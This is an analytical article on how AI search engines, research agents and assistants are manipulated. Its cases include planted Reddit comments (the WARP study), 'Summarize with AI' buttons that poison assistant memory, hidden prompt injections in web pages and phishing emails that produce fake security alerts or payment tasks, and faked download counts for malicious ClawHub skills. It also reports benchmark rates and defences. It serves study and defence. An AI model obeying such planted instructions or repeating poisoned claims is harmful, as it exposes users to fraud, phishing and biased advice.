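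Germain had almost no competition. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data on searches for the topic was a flat line. If a system passes ten pages to the model and only three discuss a subject, all three can be included, however poor they are, and the model may see nothing that contradicts a false one. On a subject that thousands of pages discuss, a new page has to outrank nearly all of them to be included.

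Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take the title with an article about a later contest, but the AI kept naming Germain. By then his claim had also appeared in his BBC article and several blog posts. He thinks these extra mentions gave him the advantage, even though the BBC article said the story was untrue.

A more commercial test had a similar result. A researcher invented a deodorant brand called Morrowen and gave it a website. Three weeks later, according to it-daily's *Experiment on the AI recommendation shelf*, ChatGPT's web search put the brand first in all four answers to questions about skin irritation from baking soda and magnesium. The brand never appeared in answers to 13 broader questions, such as which deodorant was best, and Claude and Gemini never mentioned it. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) says ChatGPT recommended the fake brand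 over real products, but that is true only of the questions about skin irritation.

Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, describes another experiment in which researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools cite. Four tools cited the concept within a week, but most of the researchers' other topics failed to catch on.

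Getting a fake company into search results is probably harder than getting a model to recommend it once it is there. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports a test by the marketing agency Fractl, which put a fabricated company next to five real ones in simulated search results. Six of the nine models recommended the fake company in 94% to 100% of runs. The simulation guaranteed that the models would see the company, so these rates don't measure how often it would appear in real search results.

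Established brands have some protection. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026) observes that large, authoritative brands tend to be cited whatever they do. *What Drives AI Citations?* found that ChatGPT favors familiar websites, and that 46% of its brand mentions had no supporting page. But this preference also gives attackers more reason to hack a familiar site or post on it, as scammers did when they put false phone numbers on university websites.

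Questions whose answers are easy to manipulate are usually asked by few people, and a false answer about a hot-dog contest doesn't cause anyone to lose money. To profit, an attacker needs a question that few pages answer but that people ask when they are about to pay someone. Examples include questions about support numbers that companies don't publish and the websites of retailers that have gone out of business.

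### Where marketing ends and attack begins

Google's spam rules depend largely on a technique's purpose. Google defines spam as techniques "used to deceive users or manipulate our Search systems" into featuring content prominently. According to PPC Land (2026), the wording about AI responses that Google added on May 15 applied existing rules rather than creating new ones.

This policy prohibits text visible only to search engines but allows text meant only for screen readers. It also allows paid links if the site marks them as paid. These distinctions make sense, but they depend on purpose, which a ranking system has to infer from the page, much as the detector in GEO-Bench did.

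Researchers tend to classify by method instead. *C-SEO Bench* (2025) uses "white-hat" for harmless improvements that lead a model to rate a page as more relevant, and "black-hat" for adversarial methods, such as planting instructions that make a model downgrade a competitor. Germain's page shows the weakness of this approach, because it was false even though it was an ordinary article with no hidden text or instructions. A shop could also use a black-hat method to promote a good product.

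Some companies publish a list of the best products in their field and put their own at the top, a practice that is harder to classify. Germain cites a study in which ChatGPT drew on such lists in about 44% of cases when asked for the best product of some kind. Someone who reads the list on the company's website can see who wrote it and discount the ranking, but an AI answer may repeat the ranking without making its origin clear. Germain also found AI answers that relied on a company's fake study of a medical product, which goes beyond marketing.

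A more useful test may be whether a text would still persuade someone who knew who wrote it and why. An accurate product description would, but a company's ranking of itself would be much less persuasive, and a scammer's phone number would persuade no one. AI search engines could act on this by stating in the answer when a recommendation comes from the company that sells the product, which doesn't require judging anyone's motives.

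Google's main penalty is to lower a site's ranking or remove it from the results. That works against a spammer's own website, but works poorly against a planted comment on a forum full of genuine ones. Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, cites WARP, a Cornell Tech paper, as evidence that manipulation is hard to stop at the source.

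## Reddit comments that reach research agents' reports

Conventional search spam often fails against AI search engines because it depends on exact search terms, which the engines reword. A popular forum thread can match many wordings of a question, and an attacker who adds a comment to one doesn't have to get a new page into the search results.

Some research agents rely heavily on such threads. A research agent, such as OpenAI's Deep Research or Google's Gemini Deep Research, runs many searches for a single question and writes a long report with citations. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) of Cornell Tech found that many questions on one topic lead these agents to the same few pages, and that the public can write on many of those pages. They call the attack this makes possible Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning (WARP).

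### Many questions, few pages

The researchers looked for topics where search engines tend to return user-generated content and bad advice could do harm, such as cancelling a subscription, finding a locksmith in an emergency or choosing an investment. They drew 11 topics at random from a larger collection, with 176 questions in total. The results therefore apply to questions that people often discuss on forums, and the rates are probably lower for questions in general.

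The researchers gave the questions to three open-source research agents: STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. All three searched Google through the same service and used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web addresses retrieved | 2,200 | 5,007 | 1,043 |
| Share from user-generated sites | 16.7% | 18.7% | 23.4% |
| User-generated pages that recurred | 54 | 163 | 40 |
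| Most questions that led to one page | 13 | 16 | 11 |

Reddit supplied between 54% and 71% of the user-generated pages. A page counts as recurring if an agent retrieved it for at least two questions on the same topic. Dividing by the size of the topic gives a recurrence score:

recurrence = questions on the topic for which the agent retrieved the page ÷ all questions on the topic

Zhang and colleagues give 48% as the highest score, which matches a page that STORM retrieved for 16 of the 33 questions about cancelling Xfinity, an American internet service. But their counts imply a higher score in a smaller topic, where OmniThink retrieved one product-comparison video for all 11 questions.

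The 176 questions behind these scores are less varied than their number suggests, because they consist of 16 starting questions and ten rewordings of each by a language model. Unsurprisingly, "how to cancel Xfinity" and a paraphrase of it bring up the same thread. The scores do establish that rewording gives little protection here, so someone who plants a comment on a recurring page doesn't need to know how a user will phrase the question.

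Recurrence also depended on the topic. STORM found 48 recurring user-generated pages about cancelling Xfinity but only one about weight-loss supplements. Recurrence varied by agent too, even though all three used the same search engine. STORM and Co-STORM, which share much of their code, had 37 of 181 recurring pages in common.

For commercial agents, the researchers could see only the pages that the final reports cited, not any others the agents may have read. User-generated sites accounted for 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations (623 of 5,157) and 0.4% of OpenAI Deep Research's (3 of 748). Almost a third of Gemini's user-generated citations, though, were to YouTube, where a stranger can comment on someone else's video but can't change it.

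404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* makes the problem sound more widespread than the study does. It reports that research agents cite user-generated content in roughly half of all queries, but the closest figure in the study is 48%, which is the score of one page within one topic.

### A simulated attack

Zhang and colleagues wrote software that sat between each open-source agent and its search results. The software added a short promotion for an invented product or business to the text the agent received, but only if the agent, on its own, retrieved a page the researchers had chosen. The researchers posted nothing on the live web.

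One example question was about the best dating apps for divorced men over 50. Without the added text, Co-STORM's report discussed real apps such as eHarmony and Hinge. With it, the report called an app that doesn't exist "the top choice" and cited the Reddit thread.

The researchers did not attack OpenAI's or Google's agents because those systems fetch pages on the companies' own servers, where outside software can't alter the results, and because the researchers considered it unethical to plant false text on real sites. They suggest that Gemini may be as vulnerable as the open-source agents because it cites so much user-generated content. The citations show that planted text could reach Gemini, but not whether Gemini would repeat it.

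The study distinguishes three outcomes: exposure (the agent retrieved and used the altered page), citation (the report cited that page), and mention (the report named the invented product). Exposure corresponds to reach, and mention is the closest of the three to acceptance. A report can cite a thread for something harmless in it, so citation alone is weak evidence that the attack worked. The table shows the results when the researchers added about 13 words to one page.

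| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Citation, all runs | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Mention, all runs | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Mention, only runs with exposure | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

The study's headline range for this test, 38% to 51%, comes from the last row, which gives the mention rate among runs in which the agent had already retrieved the page. Across all runs to which the researchers had assigned a page to alter, the attack succeeded 22% to 37% of the time. This rate is lower because it also counts runs in which the agent didn't retrieve the page. Co-STORM, for example, retrieved the page in 60.6% of runs, and the mention rate in those runs was 50.6%, which gives an overall rate of about 30.7%.

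In these tests the agents saw only the search engine's short extract from each page, because Reddit blocks simple attempts to download its threads. The researchers added their sentence directly to that extract. A real comment would appear in the extract only if the search engine chose it, so the test probably overstates how easily agents would see one on the live web.

A second test comes closer to a real comment. The researchers gave the agents whole Reddit threads with a planted passage of about 130 words at the end, altering up to three pages per topic. The planted text made up between 0.5% and 3.9% of the text the agents retrieved. The mention rate was 30% to 53% among runs with exposure and 18% to 31% across all runs. Placing the passage last made the attack harder, since some agents read only the beginning of a long page. But the test also made the attack easier, because no moderator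 could delete the passage, as one might on Reddit.

When the agents retrieved the altered page, they mentioned a made-up roadside-assistance company in 45% to 100% of reports, but a made-up cryptocurrency in only 0% to 30%. The researchers think that an unknown roadside-assistance company fits naturally into a discussion of alternatives to a motoring club, and that models are less likely to accept an unknown cryptocurrency. If so, the attack works best for ordinary-sounding claims, which readers are also less likely to question.

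### Three kinds of defence

Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the defences they examined stops the attack without making reports worse. Their evidence for this is uneven.

The simplest defence is to drop every search result from sites where anyone can post. The researchers did this with Co-STORM, blocking eight platforms including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. This removes any comment planted there, and it had little measured effect on the reports. An automated grader's average score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and citations per report fell from 14.9 to 12.9.

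The researchers argue that these measures miss what the reports lost, such as first-hand experience of a product or local knowledge of restaurants. That is plausible, since the grader mostly rewards fluent synthesis, but they have not measured it. A clearer weakness is that blocking does nothing about text planted on hacked university or company websites, where scammers have put false phone numbers.

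Another option is to check each source before the agent reads it. Using a language model to screen only user-generated pages would increase the number of model calls by 7% to 11%, and screening every page would increase it by 33% to 61%. The researchers call this prohibitively expensive, which seems too strong for an increase of 7% to 11%. They didn't test how many planted comments such a screen would catch. A small trained classifier would cost less per check, but they expect it to discard some honest comments that name a brand.

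They did test a filter that needs less computation, based on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Some older attacks used a program to search for strings of words that would steer the model, and the resulting gibberish had high perplexity. The planted comments, written by a language model, read smoothly and had lower perplexity than comments by real people, so a filter that removes surprising text would remove the genuine comments first. Reversing the filter to remove the least surprising text wouldn't help much. On the best of three measures, a random planted extract scored as more fluent than a random genuine one only about two-thirds of the time, and the reversed filter would penalise people who write well.

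The last defence is to inspect the finished report for signs of tampering. The researchers compared each altered report with the same agent's report on the same question without the planted text. These pairs were more alike than pairs of clean reports on different wordings of the question. On one scale, where 1 means identical in meaning, Co-STORM's altered and clean reports averaged 0.86, compared with 0.72 for its clean reports on different wordings. One extra recommendation hardly changes a long report, so a filter for unusual reports would miss it.

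A filter could instead check whether anything besides a single forum thread supports each recommendation. The researchers didn't try this. It would probably have caught their inventions, which existed nowhere else, but not a real company promoting its own poor product.

### A forum that changed its rules

Companies already try something similar on Reddit, according to the moderators of r/biohackers, a forum about supplements and experimental drugs. In late May 2026 they announced that they would ban new standalone posts about hormone replacement therapy and peptides, a broad class of compounds that includes approved medicines such as insulin as well as products that nobody has tested properly in humans. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* quotes them as saying that "companies are using us for AEO", or answer engine optimisation, another name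 for GEO.

The forum made the change before this coverage appeared on June 3 and before 404 Media reported on the Cornell Tech study later that month, so the publicity did not cause it. Members can still discuss the subject in weekly "megathreads", which TechSpot explains are large shared threads that the moderators can watch more easily. A thread that is replaced every week may also have less time to become a page that agents retrieve repeatedly, though nobody has tested this.

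Moderators say some marketers ask a broad question that many members will answer, then add brand names to the discussion. The accounts often have months of ordinary posts, and some belong to real people paid by a company. One moderator told 404 Media about a user who asked for advice about their cholesterol and posted screenshots from an app, then added a link to the app once the thread had attracted comments. The moderator believed the app's makers were behind the thread and eventually deleted it.

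Moderators also risk deleting too much. One worried about becoming "punitive to the people who aren't doing this maliciously". Zhang made the same point to 404 Media about restaurant tips, which look alike whether a customer or an advertiser wrote them. The new rule applies only to new posts, and PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026) notes that AI systems can still draw on the older threads.

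These reports are good evidence that moderators face a new kind of spam, but weaker evidence that the spam works. The moderators infer the companies' purpose from patterns in the posts, and none of the reports traces an AI answer back to a planted comment. One company does openly offer clients "an army of agents" that publish Reddit posts to influence AI search. The Cornell Tech simulation also found little to exploit in the forum's subject area. Its two supplement topics had almost no recurring user-generated pages, although neither was about peptides.

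Reddit says it has been removing manipulated content for 20 years and will ask suspicious automated accounts to prove that a human runs them. MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026) reports that new AI tools have reduced users' exposure to spam by 20% and remove nearly two million fake votes a day. Those figures cover all spam, so they don't show how much of the marketing aimed at AI gets through.

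Triedman told 404 Media that language models "export their trust" to the moderators of sites like Reddit and Wikipedia. Volunteers who wanted to keep a forum pleasant for its members now also do quality control for AI companies' products. Zhang thinks it is mainly up to those companies to solve the problem.

### How often agents accept an unreliable page

The Cornell Tech agents all ran on one old model, so the study can't show how much the choice of model matters. *SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 300 cases. Each case pairs an innocent question with one unreliable web page, which a language model wrote for the test. The researchers mixed that page into real search results and checked whether the agent's answer contained the specific harm the page was meant to cause. The cases cover misinformation, advertising, bias, harmful output and prompt injection, with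 60 of each.

The agent always received the bad page, so the results are comparable to the conditional rates in the WARP study and don't measure how often people encounter such pages. In a separate sample of search results, Dong and colleagues classified 4.3% of highly ranked pages (380 of 8,933) as content farms or similarly poor sources.

They also kept a draft case only if the page misled an agent based on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and the same agent avoided the harm without the page. Of 2,590 drafts, 300 passed. This filter ensures that every case can cause harm, but it makes the test harder than a random selection of bad pages would be.

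Dong and colleagues built three kinds of agent. The first runs one search using the user's exact words. The second chooses its own queries and can search up to three times. The third is a research agent that splits the question into parts, searches, reviews what it has found and searches again. On average, the first kind produced the harmful result in 63.1% of cases, the second in 49.3% and the third in 38.9%, but they tested only five models as research agents. The table compares the same five models across all three kinds of agent.

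| Harmful result | One search | Up to three searches | Research agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.5% | 77.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.5% | 70.8% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.1% | 65.8% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.8% | 64.8% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 18.9% | 4.9% | 16.1% |
| Average | 68.6% | 56.8% | 38.9% |

More searching helped four of the five models, but GPT-5-mini did worse as a research agent than with up to three searches. The extra searches probably helped by turning up legitimate pages that contradicted the bad one. The bad page appeared only in the first search, so every later search returned clean results. In contrast, an agent may retrieve the same Reddit thread several times while working on one report.

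The choice of model mattered more than the design. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, 4.6% with up to three searches, and GPT-5's was 5.0%. Models that reason before answering generally did better than those that don't. Misinformation was, on average, the hardest category for models to resist. With up to three searches, GPT-5 never obeyed an instruction hidden in a page but passed on misinformation in 8.3% of cases, so training a model to ignore commands in web pages evidently doesn't teach it to doubt false statements in them.

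Dong and colleagues added a warning to the agents' instructions that some websites might be unreliable, but found it largely ineffective. Having GPT-4.1-mini screen the search results first cut the harmful results by about half, though it caught only 44.2% of the unreliable pages. Many of those pages were easy to spot because nobody had tried to make them look convincing.

GPT-4.1-mini identified a good share of the bad pages when that was its only task, but it repeated their contents when asked to answer a question, even after a warning. A separate checking step may therefore help developers more than another line in the instructions.

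### Newer models

More recent tests suggest that some models have improved a great deal. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions about health, money, law and consumer technology, and replaced some of the search results with pages promoting a particular brand. The models recommended the brand in 13.4% of cases on average. The rate was 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini and 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Safety instructions more detailed than Dong and colleagues' reminder made these recommendations less frequent but did not eliminate them.

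Instructions hidden in a page almost never worked (0.3%). One page with forged credentials succeeded in 14.2% of cases, and three pages that seemed to agree independently succeeded in 24.8%. Repeating the same source had no effect. A single Reddit comment is therefore probably a weaker attack on these models than the same claim made on several sites.

Other tests are much less reassuring. In *DRNOISE* (2026), adding a single misleading document to the material available to a research agent cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 81.7% to 15.7%. In all 100 runs that the researchers examined with the misleading document present, the agent had retrieved both the correct and the false information. It also stopped after an average of 4.5 searches instead of 7.1.

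*The Synthetic Web* (2026) reports a similar collapse in leading models' accuracy after one false page appeared at the top of the search results, although its agents searched about as much as before. They also remained confident in their wrong answers, so a reader couldn't have used their stated confidence to spot the errors.

Some agents pay little attention to where information comes from. In *DeepStress* (2026), researchers made sources look less and less trustworthy, and Search-R1, an open-weight search agent, kept answering 78% to 80% of the questions correctly. This steady accuracy means that the agent relied on disreputable-looking pages as readily as on trustworthy-looking ones.

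The GPT-5.4 family's low rates in one test and collapse in another may be due to the different kinds of claim tested. A model can reject an unfamiliar brand because it can recommend established ones instead. It has less reason to reject a false date or figure, especially if it can't answer the question without looking it up.

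## "Summarize with AI" buttons and emails that speak through a summary

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot save facts and preferences from one conversation and use them in later ones. A planted memory can therefore affect many answers, whereas a planted web page affects an answer only if the assistant retrieves it for that question. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were using buttons on their websites to plant recommendations for themselves in these memories, a practice it called AI recommendation poisoning.

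### How one click becomes a preference

Most major assistants accept links that open a new conversation with a request already filled in. A company can put such a link behind a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. The visitor gets a summary, but the request also includes an instruction for the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

Microsoft demonstrated this with an invented productivity website, in screenshots described in The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads*. After one click, the assistant's saved memories listed the site as the user's preferred source of productivity advice. The request had said only that the site was the best source, so the assistant had recorded a company's claim about itself as the user's preference.

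Weeks later, the user may have forgotten the click, and nothing in the saved memory shows that a company wrote the request that created it. The memory might also influence what the assistant searches for, since ChatGPT can use saved memories when it writes a search query.

Suppose 1,000 people click a button and the assistant saves the memory for 300 of them. If those 300 people each ask five questions on the company's subject, and the memory changes one answer in ten, the button would bias 150 answers without the company having to get a page into any search results.

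### What Microsoft found

In a 60-day review of links to AI assistants in email traffic, Microsoft's researchers found over 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, wrongly gives the number of prompts, over 50, as the number of companies.

The count probably misses many companies, because a button on a website appears in this sample only if its link was also in an email. The count also doesn't measure what share of all such buttons contain a request to remember the company.

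All 31 were real businesses rather than scammers, and one was a security vendor. Some prompts were short requests to remember the company, while the most aggressive put complete marketing copy into the assistant's memory. Free tools and website plugins supply ready-made buttons, so a company needs little technical skill to add one.

Microsoft also warns that many of the websites host comments or forums, and that an assistant that treats a site as authoritative may also trust what strangers post there. This is plausible, but Microsoft gives no example of it happening.

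Several prompts promoted health and financial sites, where a biased answer can do the most damage. Poor advice about a treatment or an investment can harm someone's health or lose them their savings, and the mistake may take years to discover. Microsoft's examples of harm are hypothetical. In one, a finance chief commits millions to a cloud supplier that the assistant favours because of a click they have since forgotten. In another, a small business owner puts the business's reserves into cryptocurrency.

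### The marketers' defence

Casey Markee, a consultant who works with food and lifestyle bloggers, defends the buttons in Search Engine Land's *AI buttons*. He argues that most of them open a request that visitors can read, edit or ignore, which makes them more like bookmarks than attacks. Each memory also belongs to one user, so a click doesn't change the answers anyone else gets. Markee agrees that hiding instructions from the user is deceptive.

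However, his example of a good request asks the assistant to summarise a recipe and associate the website with expertise in that kind of cooking. Several prompts that Microsoft classed as poisoning are very similar. The dispute is therefore largely about whether being able to read a request counts as consenting to it. In Microsoft's demonstration, the full text was visible in the assistant's input box, but the assistant had already started to answer.

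According to Markee's figures, visitors to one food site, Leite's Culinaria, clicked the button for ingredient substitutions 5,416 times and the one for summaries 745 times. This suggests that they mostly wanted help with cooking. The clicks don't show that they wanted their assistant to favour the site in future.

The companies may not gain much either. Markee says there is no evidence that the buttons improve a site's Google ranking or earn it more citations in AI answers. Visits from ChatGPT to Leite's Culinaria rose from 232 to 1,835 between comparable five-month periods, but the site had also added written summaries to its pages, and these visits might have grown anyway.

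### How often planted memories work

Microsoft says only that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. It doesn't report how many people clicked the buttons, how often an assistant saved the memory or how often a saved memory changed a recommendation.

In laboratory tests reported in *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) planted text in documents to make assistants save false memories about the user. GPT-5.5 saved up to 99.8% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of the 200 meant to change what an agent does. When a separate program managed the memory, 41% to 74% of attacks aimed at the assistant's conversation succeeded at every step, from saving the memory to using it.

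These figures can't fill the gap in Microsoft's report. An automated search had optimized the planted text for effectiveness, while the companies used simple requests. The researchers also designed the later conversations to test the false memory's effect, whereas many of a real user's conversations would be unrelated to it.

The design of an agent's memory also affects how vulnerable it is. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compared Hermes, which loads its saved memory automatically at the start of each session, with OpenClaw, which searches its memory only when it decides to. Once Hermes had saved a planted memory, that memory affected a later session 65% of the time on average. Hermes was also much more vulnerable than OpenClaw to the subtler attacks, partly because it loads its memory automatically.

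A long history of ordinary conversations offers some protection against planted memories. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), systems with such a history usually saved planted memories about as readily as systems without one, but those memories had less effect because they competed with genuine ones for retrieval. A demonstration on a new account may therefore overstate the risk to a long-time user.

### When promotion backfires

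Planted instructions can hurt the brand they promote. In *The Injection Paradox*, Paeng (2026) gave models 40 documents about wireless earbuds and asked for recommendations. Four documents covered earbuds from Edifier, a lesser-known brand, and Paeng altered one of them. The table shows how often the Edifier earbuds were among a model's top two choices.

| | Unaltered | Instructions added | Persuasive text only | Both, in a longer document |
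|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 40% | 24% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 12% | 37% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 8% | 70% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 8% | 66% | 0% |

Instructions more than doubled GPT-4o-mini's recommendations but sharply reduced those of the two larger Claude models. Edifier lost more than the altered document's support. Opus still recommended Edifier in 28% of trials when Paeng replaced that document with a review of another brand, but in none when the document contained both instructions and persuasion. A company could therefore try to reduce recommendations of a competitor's product by planting instructions in a document about it.

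Paeng attributes the drop to safety training that teaches models to reject such instructions. That may be right, but Claude and GPT models differ in other ways, and the smallest Claude model didn't show the effect. The experiment also used retrieved documents, so a request that a user submits by clicking a button might not backfire in the same way.

Persuasive text without instructions raised Sonnet's recommendation rate from 26% to 70%. This fits the tests of search agents in which newer models ignored hidden commands but still passed on false claims.

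### Microsoft's safeguards

Microsoft says Copilot filters known forms of prompt injection, separates the user's instructions from outside content, and lets users see and delete saved memories. In several cases, Microsoft's researchers could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour.

Separating instructions from outside content probably helps more against planted documents than against buttons. A button puts the company's words where the user's request would go, so the assistant may have no reason to treat them as outside content unless it knows they came from a link.

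Microsoft advises users to check where a button leads, to treat links to AI assistants as cautiously as program downloads, and to delete memories they don't remember creating. Those memories are harder to spot when the assistant has recorded a company's claim as the user's own preference. Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation, which helps only if the explanation mentions the memory that influenced it. Microsoft provides companies with searches that find suspicious links in email and Teams messages.

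*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) tested a stricter defence, which permanently ties each memory to its origin and limits what a memory from an untrusted source can make the agent do. The defence blocked all 1,152 attempts based on four published attacks, while an agent without it followed 38% of them. The agent completed 264 of 384 ordinary tasks with or without the defence. To stop attacks through the buttons, such a system would also have to treat a request supplied by a link as coming from the website rather than the user.

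### Fake alerts in page summaries

An attacker can also put a message into a summary without changing the assistant's memory. *ChatGPhish*, published by the security company Permiso on May 29, 2026, demonstrates this with ChatGPT. The researchers added instructions to a GitHub project page and to a web page of their own, then opened each page in Firefox and used the browser's option to have ChatGPT summarise it.

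ChatGPT summarized the GitHub page, then added a fake security alert about a new device on the user's account, with a working link that the researchers had chosen. In another version, ChatGPT displayed a QR code. Someone who scans it opens the attacker's site on their phone, where the desktop browser's checks don't apply.

A third version needed no click. ChatGPT's website automatically loaded an image from a server the researchers controlled, which let them see when someone had received the summary, along with the person's IP address and browser type. An attacker could use that information to choose whom to target next.

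The demonstration worked because the model followed instructions in the page and ChatGPT's website displayed the resulting links and images as if they were part of its own answer. In TechNadu's *When Third-Party Content Appears Inside ChatGPT Responses, Trust Gets Transferred Unintentionally*, the Permiso researcher Andi Ahmeti calls this a "trust boundary problem" rather than fundamentally a problem with the model. Labels showing which links came from the page would help users, but a false phone number in plain text could still mislead them.

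Permiso argues that page summaries expose people to more attacks than email summaries, because email has spam filters and people have learned to be suspicious of it. But the attacker still needs someone to visit a particular page and ask for a summary. Permiso used its own test pages and did not report a success rate or any real victims.

### How OpenAI handled the report

Permiso's timeline gives only its own side of the exchange with OpenAI. The company reported the problem through OpenAI's disclosure programme on April 29. The next day, OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the behaviour because the report lacked detail. Permiso sent fuller instructions and screenshots on May 1. The programme first classed the new report as "not applicable", then as a duplicate of an earlier one.

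Asking Permiso for clearer steps was more reasonable than closing the Dark Sourcery report on fake phone numbers as "not reproducible". The "duplicate" label suggests OpenAI already knew about the problem, but Permiso's timeline doesn't list a fix.

Other assistants have had similar problems. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Permiso showed in March that an email could influence Microsoft Copilot's summary of it. In BrowserOS, a browser with a built-in AI agent, researchers used an article to produce a summary that could trick users into approving an authorisation request. The developers fixed that flaw in version 0.32.0.

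### Phishing emails for people and assistants

Criminals have already tried to influence email summaries. *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* (Arntz, 2026), an article for the security company Malwarebytes, describes emails that contain a lure for the recipient and hidden instructions for an AI assistant. A person might ignore such an email, then ask the assistant to summarise the inbox and find the same email presented as urgent.

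Arntz's account rests on research by the security company Barracuda, which analysed a real campaign. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the message looked like ordinary internal correspondence and had a password-protected attachment. Opening it would lead to stolen login details or malware. The hidden text could make an assistant describe the message as legitimate or urgent.

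Another example was an invoice email with instructions to add a false priority task to the summary, telling the employee to change a supplier's payment details. The employee might then send the next payment to the attacker. A task list also leaves out much of what might make the original email look suspicious, such as the sender's address and odd wording.

The emails are real, but Mascellino describes only what they could make an assistant do, and gives no case in which an assistant followed the instructions. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was. Arntz notes that whether the instructions reach the model depends on how each product prepares an email for it.

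The method predates October 2026. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) described malicious instructions for AI assistants inside harmless-looking emails in July 2025. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes another campaign, which Sublime Security saw on October 22. The attackers sent fake invoices for about $88,000, mostly to financial controllers, and included text meant for email assistants. The messages also claimed to come from the target company's leaders and offered a discount that would soon expire, so the fraud could work without an assistant's help.

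Barracuda recommends removing concealed content before an email reaches the model, checking the assistant's output, and requiring human approval for payments and changes to suppliers' details. Apollo Raines, a software developer whom Arntz quotes, thinks removing concealed content is worthwhile but expects attackers to keep finding new ways to hide text. He says people have learned to distrust email but "haven't learned to distrust their AI assistant". That trust also weakens human approval if the employee relies on the assistant's summary, so someone needs to confirm any change to payment details by calling the supplier on a number the company already has.

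## Faked download counts in the ClawHub skill registry

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through messaging apps such as Telegram and Signal. It can clear an inbox, manage a calendar and buy things. Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot, renamed it Moltbot in January at Anthropic's request, and later renamed it OpenClaw. By mid-February it had 196,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub (Willison, 2026), less than three months after the first entry in its code history.

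OpenClaw gains new abilities from skills, and ClawHub is its public registry for them. The registry grew about as fast as OpenClaw itself. Koi's *ClawHavoc* counted 2,857 skills in early February, 341 of them malicious, and Product Hunt's *ClawHub* reports more than 52,700 tools in May. According to OpenClaw's *ClawHub*, a guide from the same month, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish skills.

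Both people and the OpenClaw agent can browse ClawHub and pick skills. OpenClaw's *ClawHub CLI*, a set of instructions for the agent, recommends the registry when the agent needs "to fetch new skills on the fly". OpenClaw has full control of some machines, and any skill it installs on them has the same control.

### O'Reilly's test in January

In January 2026 Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, published a skill called "What Would Elon Do", which promised to help people make decisions like Elon Musk. According to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, anyone who used it saw a notice that they had just been harmlessly hacked.

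ClawHub showed users each skill's download count. O'Reilly found a flaw that let him raise his own skill's count past 4,000, which put it in first place. He told The Stack that the counter had no limits and didn't check whether one person was downloading the same skill repeatedly. Developers in seven countries ran the skill before he ended the experiment.

Hacker Noob Tips' *The #1 Most Downloaded AI Skill Was Malware* puts the number of developers at 16, within eight hours. The Stack doesn't give a number. The figure appears to come from O'Reilly's own posts, so articles that repeat it don't independently confirm it. Sixteen is a small number, but developers are better placed than most people to read a skill's files before running it.

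O'Reilly told 404 Media that an attacker who compromises a supply chain is "hijacking trust" that people have "already placed in someone else". That describes taking over the account of a developer who has spent years publishing useful tools. In his own test, O'Reilly didn't need an established developer's account, because the fake download count made an unknown publisher look popular.

### Silverfort's test in March

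Two months later the security company Silverfort did much the same thing through a different flaw. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes a skill that offered to connect OpenClaw to Outlook so that the agent could schedule meetings and manage email. Each time the skill ran, it also sent the user's username and the computer's full network name to Silverfort, and nothing identified the skill as malicious.

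The researchers requested more than 20,000 fake downloads, and within minutes the skill led its category. Over six days it ran about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities, including runs at several public companies.

The 3,900 is a count of executions, not victims. It averages 650 a day, which could mean 650 agents using the skill once a day or 65 agents using it ten times a day. Silverfort had the usernames and could have counted distinct users, but it reports only executions and places. O'Reilly's 16 is a count of people, so the two results don't show that the second test was hundreds of times more effective.

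Neither test measured how much the false count contributed, which would have required a second, similar skill with a true count of zero. Silverfort assumes that nobody would have installed its skill without the faked downloads. This is probably close to the truth, but many OpenClaw users also want an email and calendar tool. A skill that imitates Elon Musk has less obvious practical appeal, so O'Reilly's result, though smaller, is better evidence that the ranking itself attracted people.

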